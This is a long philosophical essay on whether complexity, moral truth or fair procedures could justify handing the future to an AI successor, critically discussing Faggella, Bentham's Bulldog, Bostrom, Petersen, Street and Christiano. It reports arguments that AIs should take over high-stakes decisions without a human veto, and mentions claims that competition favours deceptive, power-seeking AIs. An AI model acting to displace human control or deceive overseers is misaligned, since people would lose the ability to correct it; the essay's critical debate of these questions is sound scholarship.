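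People who think complexity is what matters usually have brains, rainforests or cities in mind. One exact measure is Kolmogorov complexity, which Wiles explains in *Kolmogorov Complexity vs. Computational Irreducibility* as the length of the shortest possible description of an object. For a string of digits, that description is the shortest computer program that prints it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because "print 01 half a million times" describes them completely.

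A million coin flips almost certainly have no such shortcut. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits. English is full of patterns that a program can exploit, so by this measure a hard drive full of coin flips is more complex than the same drive full of Shakespeare. A successor that maximized Kolmogorov complexity would fill the universe with random noise.

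Entropy leads to a similar result. It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same from outside. If ten gas molecules can spread from half a box into the whole box, each has twice as much room, so together they have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many arrangements. The gas has the most entropy when it is spread evenly. Gravity complicates this for the universe as a whole, because matter has more entropy after it collapses into a black hole than it had as gas. But a universe of black holes is no more appealing than one of evenly spread gas.

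Someone might then propose the opposite, negentropy, a measure of order. Critics sometimes object that negentropy would be highest in a universe at absolute zero with nothing moving. This is nearly right if negentropy just means low entropy. A perfect crystal's entropy falls to zero at absolute zero, although its atoms still move slightly because of quantum effects.

It is wrong on another common definition, which takes negentropy to be the difference between a system's entropy and the most it could have with the same energy. A perfect crystal at absolute zero has the least energy it can have, so its atoms can be arranged in only one way. Its actual and maximum entropy are both zero, and so its negentropy is zero too. A charged battery has much more negentropy, because it stores a lot of energy in an orderly form.

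Correcting the physics doesn't make negentropy a more attractive measure. The total entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease, and living things raise it by staying alive. A successor that wanted to preserve as much negentropy as possible would therefore store energy and never use it.

Intelligence is one candidate standard, though people disagree on how to define it. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula that scores an agent by the total reward it can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The score doesn't depend on whether the agent earns that reward by curing malaria or by counting grains of sand, or on whether it feels anything.

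A measure of the spread of life depends on what one counts. If one counts living cells, a galaxy covered in bacterial slime could easily score higher than a galaxy of civilisations.

A stage of evolution isn't worth having just because it comes next. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes scenarios in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating the forms of life we care about. Competing digital minds might, for instance, lose any capacity for enjoyment that used more computing power than it helped them gain. On a longer timescale, complexity in our universe rises, peaks and then falls while entropy keeps rising, according to the physicist Sean Carroll, who is quoted in the essay *Peak complexity*. If being later made a stage better, the best stage would be the last one, when the universe is cold and empty.

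### Exact measures and loose ones

Advocates of these measures can say that they don't want noise, slime or an unused battery, but then they are judging the measures by some other standard.

| Exact measure | What would score highest | What an advocate might add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Random noise | The patterns must be interesting |
| Negentropy, as unused order | A charged battery that nobody uses | The order must be doing something worthwhile |
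| Legg and Hutter's intelligence | An expert at earning any reward at all | The goals must be wise |
| Number of living cells | Microbes everywhere | The lives must be good ones |

Every addition in the last column reintroduces a human judgement. Advocates of a standard that owes nothing to human values therefore face a dilemma. If they define the measure exactly, following it means choosing futures they reject, but if they leave it loose, as Faggella does with potentia, people have to use their own values to decide what counts as more of it.

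An advocate could accept the noise or the slime and be consistent, but would still not have given the rest of us a reason to agree.

The test may seem unfair, because many good things are bad in excess. Complexity might be a good sign of value within the range we are used to, since a rainforest is both more complex and more valuable than a car park. Someone who wants complexity only up to a point needs a further standard for where that point is, just as cooks rely on taste to decide when to stop adding salt to soup.

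Maximizing a familiar human value can also have unwelcome results, as the example of the Baskers showed for pleasure. Someone who openly relies on human judgement can respond by adding knowledge or friendship to their list of values, but someone who claims not to rely on it can't do this without giving up that claim.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* shows how a formal measure can leave the disputed question to human choice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines total welfare as

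W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) [U(C_Y) + λ·V(X_A)] dt

Here U(C_Y) is the welfare humans get from what they consume, V(X_A) is the welfare unverified AI agents get from the resources they consume, and e^(−rt) gives less weight to later times. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the agents' welfare. Setting λ to 0 treats the agents as parasites, and setting it to 1 treats them as humanity's successors.

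Suppose, leaving time aside, that one world contains 50 units of human welfare and none for AI agents, while another contains 10 for humans and 90 for agents. If λ is the weight given to the agents' welfare, the second world is better when 10 + 90λ is more than 50, or when λ is above about 0.44. Further measurement of the two worlds can't determine what λ should be, and the paper treats it as something for society to choose.

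### Processes and better forests

Some people who have followed Faggella's interviews think this criticism misreads him. They interpret potentia as an open-ended process in which life becomes more complex while respecting the individuality of the humans in it, not as a quantity to be maximized. On this reading, the question is what kind of process should shape the future, rather than whether humans or AIs should be in charge. Faggella's own material offers some support for this. In *Planetary Computation and the Future of Life*, he writes of expanding "the process of life beyond humanity", and his interview with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson is titled *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*. But his written definition does compare amounts, since it requires "more" of several things than humanity has.

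A process with no end point need not have a maximum, so the maximisation test may not apply to this interpretation. But it still needs an account of what makes the process good. Viruses and immune systems have been producing new forms in response to each other for a very long time, and few people would want that contest to dominate the future. The version that Faggella's defenders describe is more attractive because it respects individuals, and respect for individuals is a human value.

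A different reply is that bad definitions don't refute every kind of succession. Critics have imagined a man who offers to replace a forest with plastic trees and drones, promising a walker more of whatever she says she likes about it, such as the greenness or the birdsong. Defenders of succession answer that the plastic forest is obviously worse, and that a better one is easy to imagine. It could have trees as tall as redwoods, with plants growing in the soil that collects on their branches, and fireflies but no ticks. Someone who loves forests might be delighted with it. Similarly, a person who had spent decades with a compassionate and poetic AI might want it, rather than children, to carry on as their descendant.

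This person isn't trying to maximise anything, so the problems with complexity and negentropy don't affect them. They judge a successor by the qualities they would hope to find in a child, and would need to know that the AI really had those qualities and hadn't just charmed them.

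## Moral truth as a standard above human values

Someone who wants a successor to maximise complexity has to accept whatever outcome contains the most of it, even if that is noise or bacterial slime. A moral realist who wants a successor to do what is right avoids this problem, because they haven't specified a quantity to maximise. If filling the universe with noise would be wrong, a successor that did what is right wouldn't do it.

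Realism is therefore a more promising way to free a succession argument from human values. On this view, "better" means closer to the moral truth, which a successor might know better than we do. Step 4 of the charge then fails, because the successor's score by human values is only evidence for the verdict.

A pupil can learn arithmetic from a teacher who makes mistakes and later find those mistakes, because the right answers don't depend on the teacher. An AI could likewise learn ethics from human writing and then correct the mistakes in it, of which there are probably many. Many past societies kept slaves or tortured prisoners, and most of their members saw nothing wrong with it. If those people were mistaken, and not merely different from us, then we are probably mistaken about something too, and a better reasoner might find out what.

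### Handing over to reflective AIs

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives the fullest recent argument of this kind. Bentham's Bulldog is the pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, once they have passed a series of checks. He wants these AIs to change their values in response to good moral arguments rather than preserve whatever humans value now. Humans would survive and could keep the solar system, so the succession would mainly be a transfer of control. This might happen peacefully if people gave political rights to digital minds, which could then greatly outnumber human voters.

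He claims that AIs could surpass us in virtue, intellect and speed. Evolution shaped people without regard for goodness, whereas developers can aim directly at compassion and honesty, so he sees less of a limit on how virtuous an AI could be. He thinks AIs are already nicer than people, and says he would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. He argues that greater intellect would help with problems such as how to divide up the resources of space without wasting them in a race, and that speed would matter because some threats might develop faster than any human could decide how to respond. He also rejects a human veto, arguing that letting a complete amateur overrule Magnus Carlsen's moves would not produce better chess.

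Intellect and speed help with almost any aim, so people can value them in a decision-maker whatever they think about ethics. Virtue is different because "nicer" and "friendlier" are human compliments, and the essay uses them in the human sense. The chess comparison also overlooks that we know Carlsen is good because he wins games, and even an amateur can see who has won, whereas we have no comparably clear way to judge moral decisions.

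Bentham's Bulldog describes three possible futures: an optimal world, a compromise world and an unguided world. He guesses that the compromise world has less than 10% of the value of the optimal one, and that the unguided world has less than 10% of the value of the compromise world.

| World | How people or AIs use its resources | Value, if the optimal world scores 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | To produce as much value as possible by the right set of values | 100 |
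| Compromise | To do as well as possible by a compromise among reasonable moral views | Below 10 |
| Unguided | Without aiming at any particular set of moral values, much as now | Below 1 |

He expects a well-managed handoff to produce the optimal world if moral realism is true and the compromise world if it isn't. Without a handoff, he expects the unguided world.

The gaps are so large because he thinks a mistake about one hard question can lose nearly all the possible value. His example is a dispute in population ethics between totalists, who add up everyone's welfare, and critical-level theorists, who think an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above a certain level. Suppose the same resources could support either 100 people with 100 units of welfare each or a million people with one unit each. For a totalist, the small population is worth 10,000 and the large one 1,000,000,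 so choosing the small one loses 99% of the possible value. A critical-level theorist who sets the level at 10 subtracts 10 from each person's welfare before adding up. The small population is then worth 100 × 90 = 9,000, and the large one 1,000,000 × (−9) = −9,000,000.

An AI that picked the wrong theory would make the same mistake and have more power to act on it. In a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks AIs that fell short would probably still get closer than humans. But if he is right about how much value a near miss can lose, getting closer may not help much.

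### If there is no moral truth

The essay leaves it to the AI to work out whether moral truth exists. The AI would follow any objective moral truths it found, and if it found that there are none, it would pursue a reasonable compromise among human values. Bentham's Bulldog approves of a similar passage in Anthropic's published guidance for its AI, Claude. Anthropic hopes Claude will be good according to a "true, universal ethics" if there is one. Failing that, it hopes Claude will follow whatever consensus humanity's moral traditions would grow into, and failing that, the guidance's own ideals, as people committed to them would refine them.

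This is a sensible way to hedge, but it gives the AI one more philosophical question to answer, and people would have to trust the answer. A reader commenting on the essay on Forethought's site pointed out that the AI would have to follow both instructions until it could prove or disprove moral realism, and that nobody knows how much weight each should get in the meantime. On Forethought's podcast, the essay's author leaned towards telling AIs to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection. He expects the two to converge in the end. If they do, the choice of instruction matters less, but moral truth is also less of an alternative to human values than it first appears.

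Some people may not want to follow moral truth even if an AI finds it. An environmentalist might care about forests and rivers, and not about "the good, whatever it is". Philosophers call the first kind of concern *de re* and the second *de dicto*. One of the replies Bentham's Bulldog gives is that people mostly care about what happens near Earth, so a deal could let ordinary human values govern the solar system while AIs pursued moral truth with the rest of the universe. He also says that human values will drift anyway unless someone locks them in, and that a future without a handoff could be terrible by the environmentalist's own standards.

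His more ambitious reply is that we have reason to want what we would want if we knew more. If a glass contains poison, someone about to drink from it has a reason not to, even if they don't know about the poison. He says that if there are moral truths, our better-informed selves would care about them, so we should too.

The poison example is convenient because the drinker wants to stay alive both before and after learning about the poison. According to an AI-generated critique that a reader posted on Forethought's site, moral reflection might change what someone ultimately wants, and people who don't already accept moral realism have been given no reason to go along with that. The environmentalist, for example, isn't missing a fact about forests. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that hardly anyone is in this position, because most people who believe in moral facts care about them, and most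 people who don't care about them don't believe in them either. That may well be true, but the problem would remain for the few people in this position.

### Bostrom's moral rightness

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considered a proposal he called "moral rightness". An AI's builders would give it the goal of doing what is morally right and rely on its superior intelligence to work out what that is, instead of writing a moral theory into it. According to a 2020 summary of the book, an AI that couldn't find suitable moral truths would either shut itself down or do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, an idea known as coherent extrapolated volition.

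*Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014) quotes an example of Bostrom's worry that the moral truth might be bad for us. Suppose an action is right only if no other available action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. A morally perfect AI might then convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains don't produce pleasure efficiently, so we would probably all die. Bostrom preferred to set aside one galaxy, the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. This would be a tiny sacrifice proportionally, since about a hundred billion galaxies would still be available for pleasure.

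Bostrom admitted that anyone who chooses the preserve doesn't put acting rightly above everything else, but he thought the choice was consistent with giving morality great weight. Häggström doubts this. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so he considers what happens elsewhere irrelevant, just as a murderer can't excuse himself by saying that more than seven billion other people are still alive. Choosing the preserve might mean that 10²⁴ beings live good lives in the Milky Way instead of 10⁴⁵ beings who would be even happier. If the theory is true, this would be a far greater wrong than anything people have ever done on Earth. Häggström nevertheless shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

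The deal in the 2026 essay has the same structure, with the solar system in place of the Milky Way. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that it would allow serious moral errors nearby, but thinks good values everywhere else would justify it. People who insist on keeping a galaxy, or even one solar system, whatever the moral truth turns out to be, are letting some human values overrule it, though the deal may be wise as a political bargain. Katja Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 24*, a reading group guide to Bostrom's book, also doubts that anyone needs to choose moral truth first. If people care about it, she says, an AI that set out to do what they would want on reflection would look into it anyway.

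### Petersen's route from goals to ethics

Bostrom assumed that someone would have to give the AI its moral aim. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tried to show that a superintelligence might become ethical even if its builders only wanted it to make paperclips.

Petersen's argument begins with the difficulty of defining a paperclip. It is unclear whether staples count, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or a clip in a world with no paper and nobody left to use it. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal is. This is puzzling because learning needs a standard of correctness, and whatever standard the AI used to correct its goal would seem to be its real goal. Petersen replies that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well the AI's aims and beliefs fit together. Coherence has enough content to rule out some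 aims but not enough to be a goal itself. He thinks people reason this way when they work out what they really want.

He then argues that coherence extends over time, so a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. His example is Hortense, a character the philosopher Sharon Street developed from an example by Derek Parfit. Hortense cares about all her future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. To save money on anaesthetic, she books a painful operation for a Tuesday. But when Tuesday comes she will care about the pain and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She looks more like two people in conflict than one person with odd tastes.

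"Future self" is a vague idea for software, because a program can copy itself, split or swap memories. An AI that cared about its future selves' goals would therefore have no clear point at which to stop caring. Petersen extends this argument back to the AI's designers. The AI would see that they gave it its goal for reasons of their own, and would interpret the goal in light of those reasons. An AI built to make paperclips, for example, would notice that paperclips are for clipping paper. There is no sharp boundary between the designers' goals and other people's either, so the AI would end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

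Petersen gives his whole argument about a 30% chance of being right, and he exempts AIs whose goals are simple enough to program directly. The step backwards looks especially weak, because children often know exactly what their parents wanted them to become, understand why, and do something else. If the argument works, the AI's ethics will be built from the goals of humans and other creatures. Petersen would then have shown that a superintelligence might be good by a widely shared standard, but not that it had found a standard above those goals.

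### Knowing the good without pursuing it

Even if there are moral truths and a successor knows them, it might ignore them, just as a historian can master the rules of a dead religion without following them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds, roughly, that almost any values are compatible with arbitrarily high intelligence. According to *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, he argued that this could be true even if Hume was wrong to think that beliefs can't motivate action without a desire.

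*Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) describes two positions on whether moral judgements motivate. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges stealing to be wrong must have at least a little motivation not to steal, while externalists think a person could make that judgement and have no such motivation. Even if internalism is true, an AI that knew the good might not pursue it, because a little motivation is easily outweighed. An AI with no moral motivation at all could still predict exactly what a good person would do and then do the opposite. This wouldn't refute internalism, because internalists would say that the AI wasn't making real moral judgements.

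Petersen mentions a similar case from the philosopher Allan Gibbard: a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Caligula's reasoning need not be faulty. Häggström thinks some unknown principle might lead every sufficiently intelligent being to discover morality and act on it, though he guesses that there isn't one.

This objection is serious for people who expect goodness to follow from intelligence, but less so for the handoff essay. Its author told Forethought's podcast that smart AIs won't necessarily converge on good values, and his proposal requires developers to build AIs that want to find the moral truth and act on it. He uses the gap between knowledge and motivation as a reason to prefer AI rule to AI advice. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it, and he expects that they would similarly fail to act on an AI's moral discoveries.

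Another reader on Forethought's site asked why an AI aligned with human values would endorse the moral truth if human values are far from it. The best answer is probably that developers should align the AI with the human wish to get ethics right, and let that wish correct other human values. This is coherent, and many people do have that wish, but the successor would then follow moral truth because humans wanted it to.

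### Other communities' words for "good"

A successor that wants to do what is good also has to mean the same thing by "good" as we do. Hilary Putnam raised the general problem by imagining a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula. When people there say "water", they mean their liquid and we mean ours, so nobody is making a mistake.

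In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a moral version of the story against realists such as Richard Boyd, who thought that "good" works rather like "water" and refers to whatever property regulates our use of the word. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" to praise, blame and decide what to do, as we do. But suppose good consequences regulate our use of the words and certain duties regulate theirs, perhaps because they feel guilt more strongly than we do and sympathy less. If Boyd is right, a human who says that it is right to lie to prevent suffering and a Twin Earther who says that it isn't could both be telling the truth about different things. That seems wrong to Horgan and Timmons, because the human and the Twin Earther appear to disagree.

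AIs could turn out to be Moral Twin Earthers. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, argues that people change their moral views largely when a surprise breaks a habit, and that machines don't have habits in this sense. She expects machines' moral outlook to move away from ours until we may no longer understand it. Lu notes that an AI might reason about morality without humanlike emotions, desires or beliefs, and thinks that existing theories of what moral language means may need rebuilding to cover it. If such an AI says that it has found out what is good, its discovery may be about what it means by "good" rather than what we mean.

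Realists can use the Twin Earth story to support their view. If humans and Twin Earthers really disagree, they must be talking about the same thing, and one of them must be wrong. Both use "good" to settle how to act, and perhaps any word used that way refers to the same property, whoever uses it. An AI that used "good" in this way would then be talking about the same property as we are, and could know more about it than we do.

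Matti Eklund examines this idea in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He worries about a possible community whose word "right*" plays the same role as our "right" but applies to different actions. Each community's actions fit its own concept but not the other's. There are objective facts about which actions are right and which are right*, and neither community need be wrong about any of them. If someone asked which concept *ought* to guide us, we would answer using our "ought" and they would answer using theirs, and each "ought" could favour the concept of the community that uses it.

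Moral realism would then be true without settling whether humans or their AI successor should give way. To avoid this result, a realist has to show that a moral word's role is enough to determine what it refers to, so that rivals like "right*" are impossible. That may be true, but it is a substantial claim about language, and it isn't obvious why exactly one property should fit the role.

In a note, Bentham's Bulldog addresses the related worry that moral facts might turn out to be only facts about how people use moral words. Bentham's Bulldog says the AI should then proceed as though there were no moral truth, and should follow moral facts only if there is "some deep reason to follow them". This guards well against a trivial kind of realism, but it doesn't remove Eklund's problem, since another community could have its own word for "reason".

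### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Even if "good" has one meaning that we share with our successors, we still need some way to recognise what is good, and we would start from our own moral judgements. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), Sharon Street argues that a realist has little reason to trust those judgements.

Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Almost everyone thinks they have reason to stay alive and look after their children, and creatures who thought otherwise left fewer descendants. Street asks moral realists how this influence relates to the independent moral truth they believe in.

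The realist could say that the directions in which evolution pushed our values had nothing to do with moral truth. It would then be a remarkable coincidence if our values had ended up near it. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

The realist could instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truth. Street thinks this is bad science. Parents who feel that they must feed their children do feed them, and the children survive. This explains the feeling whether or not it is correct, so adding that it is true explains nothing more. She concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on what we value.

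The dilemma matters here because the case for AI rule often starts from the same facts about evolution. Bentham's Bulldog treats our evolution as a reason to doubt our virtue, but evolution also shaped the judgements we would use to recognise a virtuous AI. One reader on Forethought's site asked him to name the most recently discovered moral truth and the evidence that it was true. The wrongness of slavery would be a fair candidate. But most of us would cite as evidence how wrong slavery seems when we think about the slaves, and Street questions whether we can trust how things seem to us.

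Bentham's Bulldog has at least the beginning of an answer to Street. He points out that people evolved intelligence because it helped them reproduce, and that their philosophical ability was a by-product, as the ability to do advanced mathematics presumably was. General reasoning might have led people to moral truths that they didn't need for survival, and might lead a superintelligence to many more.

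The by-product reply works best for questions that reasoning can settle alone. Moral arguments usually need starting premises, such as that pain is bad, and Street sees the influence of evolution in those premises. Bentham's Bulldog concedes most of this. He says that reflection might only make beliefs more consistent, and that someone who starts from the wrong premises could stay wrong however carefully they reflect.

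The fact that AIs didn't evolve on the savannah doesn't help much either. He expects them to pick up many human intuitions from human writing, and any distortions would presumably come too. But a participant in Grace's reading group worried that an AI without those intuitions might be unable to start doing ethics at all, because it couldn't tell which theories were plausible. AIs may also undergo selection themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour AIs that deceive people and seek power. A population of AIs selected in this way would have a Darwinian dilemma too.

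### The third-factor reply

Many realists think Street's first option is more defensible than she makes it look. Some third factor might explain why our moral beliefs and the moral truth roughly agree even though neither caused the other, just as two clocks can agree because someone set them both.

David Enoch proposed a version of this in 2010. His argument assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution favoured beliefs that help people survive, so it inclined us to believe that survival, and what promotes it, is good. If the assumption is right, those beliefs are often true, even though evolution did not select them for their truth. Knut Skarsaune offered a similar argument, which assumes instead that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad.

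These arguments are valid, and they show that a realist can explain the agreement without a miracle. But "survival is good" is a moral judgement, one of the first that Street would expect evolution to give us whether or not it was true. Enoch uses a human moral judgement to show that human moral judgements are reliable, just as Roxanne uses her fuel gauge's readings to show that the gauge is reliable.

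Defenders reply that this is no worse than the circle Alston found in perception, so it doesn't refute Enoch by itself. But checks on eyesight can reveal its errors. People have found by looking, measuring and touching that sticks only seem to bend in water and that eyes have a blind spot. The third-factor argument is much less likely to reveal errors in moral beliefs.

An example from Darwin shows why. If people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote in *The Descent of Man*, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher among these bees could reply to Street that the survival of the hive is good, that evolution gave bees a sense of duty that protects the hive, and that this sense is therefore a fairly good guide to the truth. Her argument is as good as Enoch's by the same test, and it would lead her to go on killing her brothers.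 Enoch may well be right if he says that she is wrong about what is good, but he would be relying on human judgement again.

Realists who already trust their basic moral judgements can reasonably go on doing so. They might argue that people know pointless agony is bad, and can use judgements as secure as that to find a better reasoner who will correct their other judgements. This argument has no obvious mistake and is probably the most defensible realist case for a successor, though it begins by trusting some human values.

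Lu thinks that if there are discoverable moral facts, a superintelligence is much more likely than we are to discover them, but that people might still doubt that it has access to them. Häggström describes a case that would test whether people trust it, in which an AI reports that pleasure and suffering are all that matter and that every conscious life, even one that feels happy, contains more suffering than pleasure. The best possible world would then have no conscious beings in it. We could object that most of us enjoy our lives, and the AI could answer that evolution has deluded us about that.

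If moral realism is true, the AI's report is correct or incorrect whatever we think of it, so "better" no longer has to mean "better by human values", and its meaning is no longer circular. But people would still have to use human judgement to decide whether the AI had made a discovery or gone wrong.

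## Tests of reciprocity, impartial choice and idealised reflection

People might find it easier to agree on how to choose a successor than on what a good successor would value. Two children who both want the bigger slice of cake can still agree that one should cut and the other choose. If a fair procedure selected a successor, people might accept the result without first agreeing on a list of human goods.

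### Christiano's good successors

In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which AIs we might be happy to see spread through the universe in pursuit of their own aims, even if alignment had failed. He called this his best guess for the highest-impact question in moral philosophy.

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth more than 90. He guessed that unaligned AIs would recover about 25% of the expected value that people lose by failing at alignment, but said that more thought could move his estimate down to 0% or above 90%.

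He warned against answering the question on the basis of sympathy. People who think of AIs as our children imagine them filling the galaxies with strange new art. He thought it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo filling the galaxies with its version of profit. Developers may also learn to build AIs that seem more human than humans do, and then anyone who doubted these AIs would look like a monster. Even if an AI can suffer and deserves kindness, what it wants to do with the universe may be worthless.

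Christiano's case for accepting some unaligned AIs starts from the golden rule. He wants to help people who can never repay him, largely because he would want their help if their situations were reversed. He has similar intuitions about aliens, and an unaligned AI might be like an alien civilisation that happened to arrive after us.

Christiano developed this idea with a thought experiment that he admitted was "completely insane". In it, we simulate the Earth and rerun evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and let them take over. They would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than we do, so they would be safe from ecological disaster and better placed to keep up with any AI they built. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own planet and get someone else's. Christiano thinks this exchange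 would be much better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction.

A selfish civilisation could accept a new planet and keep its old one, so Christiano would test the simulated civilisation first and hand over control only if its members would do the same for a simulation of their own. They would have to believe that they had evolved naturally, so the simulators would need to give them a convincing sky and fossil record. We can't be sure that nobody is testing us this way, and he thinks this gives even selfish people a reason to be generous.

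Christiano would rather build aligned AI even if he knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. Aligned AI would let people think for longer and hand over to a successor later if they still wanted to. He regards an unaligned successor as a plausible plan B.

### Replies to Christiano

One reader replied that a generous civilisation might not check who it is being generous to. If it would hand control to anybody, choosing it is no better than choosing a civilisation at random. We would want the test to require that a civilisation hand control only to others that pass it, but this makes the definition recursive.

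Christiano thought that we could watch what the simulated civilisation did. The reader objected that a perfect simulation has to use less computing power than the civilisation that runs it, and the same is true of any simulation inside that one. Perfect simulation can therefore pass control only to smaller and smaller civilisations. To hand over to anyone else, people would have to predict what aliens would do without watching them, which the reader thought might be as hard as aligning an AI.

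Very different minds could pass a test of reciprocity, because it requires so little. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom discusses powerful minds elsewhere that might even live under different physical laws. Such minds could still make deals if they wanted things and could predict each other. But because the test requires so little, passing it is weak evidence of what a successor would do with our galaxies. Paperclip-makers might pass because they expected the shuffle to produce more paperclips overall. Handing over to them would be good for us only if it led to someone with better aims gaining control somewhere else.

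The golden rule also depends on what the person following it wants. Another reader imagined AIs that improve themselves by discarding less capable versions. If these AIs are content to be replaced by something better, they could replace us while treating us as they would want to be treated.

Christiano's argument is more convincing for a civilisation that evolved as we did. He guesses that it wouldn't matter morally if the simulated planets were 10% smaller than real ones, because the value of a civilisation probably doesn't depend on such details. That is a human judgement about which features of our history matter, and it gives us more reason than the test does to expect something good from the successor.

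In a further reply, one reader argued that Christiano had confused whether an AI has roughly human values with whether anyone deliberately designed it to have them. If we would be glad to give the simulated civilisation control, the reader said, we must expect its values to agree with ours at some level. On this view, an AI that nobody deliberately aligned is valuable when its values happen to agree with ours.

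Whether this is right depends on what "aligned" means. Christiano uses the word narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks its owner likes them is aligned in this sense, even if the owner prefers oranges. The simulated civilisation isn't trying to do what we want, so it is unaligned however well it behaves. In a broader sense, an AI is aligned if its values lead it to do things that we would endorse. A good successor is then aligned by definition.

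The reply is correct, then, in the broad sense. It shows that Christiano's test relies on our values, and he would probably agree, since he defines a good successor by what he would prefer. But the reply doesn't show that only an AI built to serve us could be a good successor.

### The ideal observer

An older way to make a judgement fair is to imagine a perfectly fair judge. Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine them. It is also consistent, has no personal interests or emotions at stake, and is otherwise "normal".

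Firth left moral facts off the list to avoid a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) explains that defining right acts as those an ideal observer approves of would be useless if "ideal" just meant always getting it right. The observer therefore needs some other reason to approve of things.

In *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, Harman (1986) compares such theories with a theory of colour on which an object is red if it would look red to normal observers in good light. "Normal" here has to mean something like "with normal human eyes", because even in good light, a dog can hardly tell red from green. Similarly, a judge who knew everything and had nothing at stake might see a murder and feel nothing.

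Eighteenth-century philosophers gave their impartial spectators different feelings and so reached different moral theories. Francis Hutcheson's spectator is benevolent, so the best act is the one that produces the most happiness. Adam Smith's spectator approves of reactions that people can sympathise with. We find it hard to sympathise with someone who howls over a scratched knee, so Smith gives more importance to self-control and doesn't simply add up pleasures and pains.

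Hutcheson and Smith were describing human beings, and a successor's feelings could be much further from either account. A paperclip-maker that was normal for its kind could know all the facts, favour no factory over another, and still approve of whatever made the most paperclips. A mind very different from ours could have the observer's knowledge and consistency, but it would need some of our feelings to approve of the same things as the observer.

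Some defenders of the theory accept that the observer is human. Kawall (2001), in *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity*, derives the observer's ideal traits from what psychologically healthy humans consider ideal. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, thinks that Firth's observer is too godlike for us to know its reactions or care about them. He prefers to build one from ordinary life, as Smith did. On this account, we learn to see ourselves as other people see us, notice that they are often biased or badly informed, and imagine somebody who isn't.

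Ben-Moshe thinks this can take people beyond the prejudices of their own society. A spectator who took on the norms of a slaveholding society might consider only the interests of slaveholders, but a universal spectator would consider those of everyone the act affects. This gives people a way to criticise their own values, which supports those who deny step 5 of the charge. However, Smith called his spectator "the representative of mankind", who might still have little in common with an AI.

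Ideal observer theory can at least avoid putting humans first. Taliaferro (1988), in *The Environmental Ethics of the Ideal Observer*, argues that it is not "homocentric", and an observer who vividly imagined the pain of other animals would presumably mind it. But some critics accuse the theory of assuming part of what it sets out to explain, because impartiality is itself a moral ideal. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, replies that impartiality can't be an obvious moral ideal, because philosophers such as Bernard Williams have disputed whether it is desirable. This reply weakens the accusation of circularity but makes the choice of an impartial judge more controversial.

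### The veil of ignorance

John Rawls wanted fair rules to come from a choice rather than from a judge. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, race, talents or even what they will want from life. Because each of them could end up in anyone's position, they have a reason to avoid rules that would be terrible for anyone.

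To apply this to succession, we could ask which future people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be human or AI. But someone first has to decide who is behind the veil. The philosopher Bernard Gert pointed out that people are impartial only towards a particular group and in a particular respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a professor who treats her five children equally and judges job candidates on merit. She is impartial within each group but doesn't give the candidates the care she gives her children.

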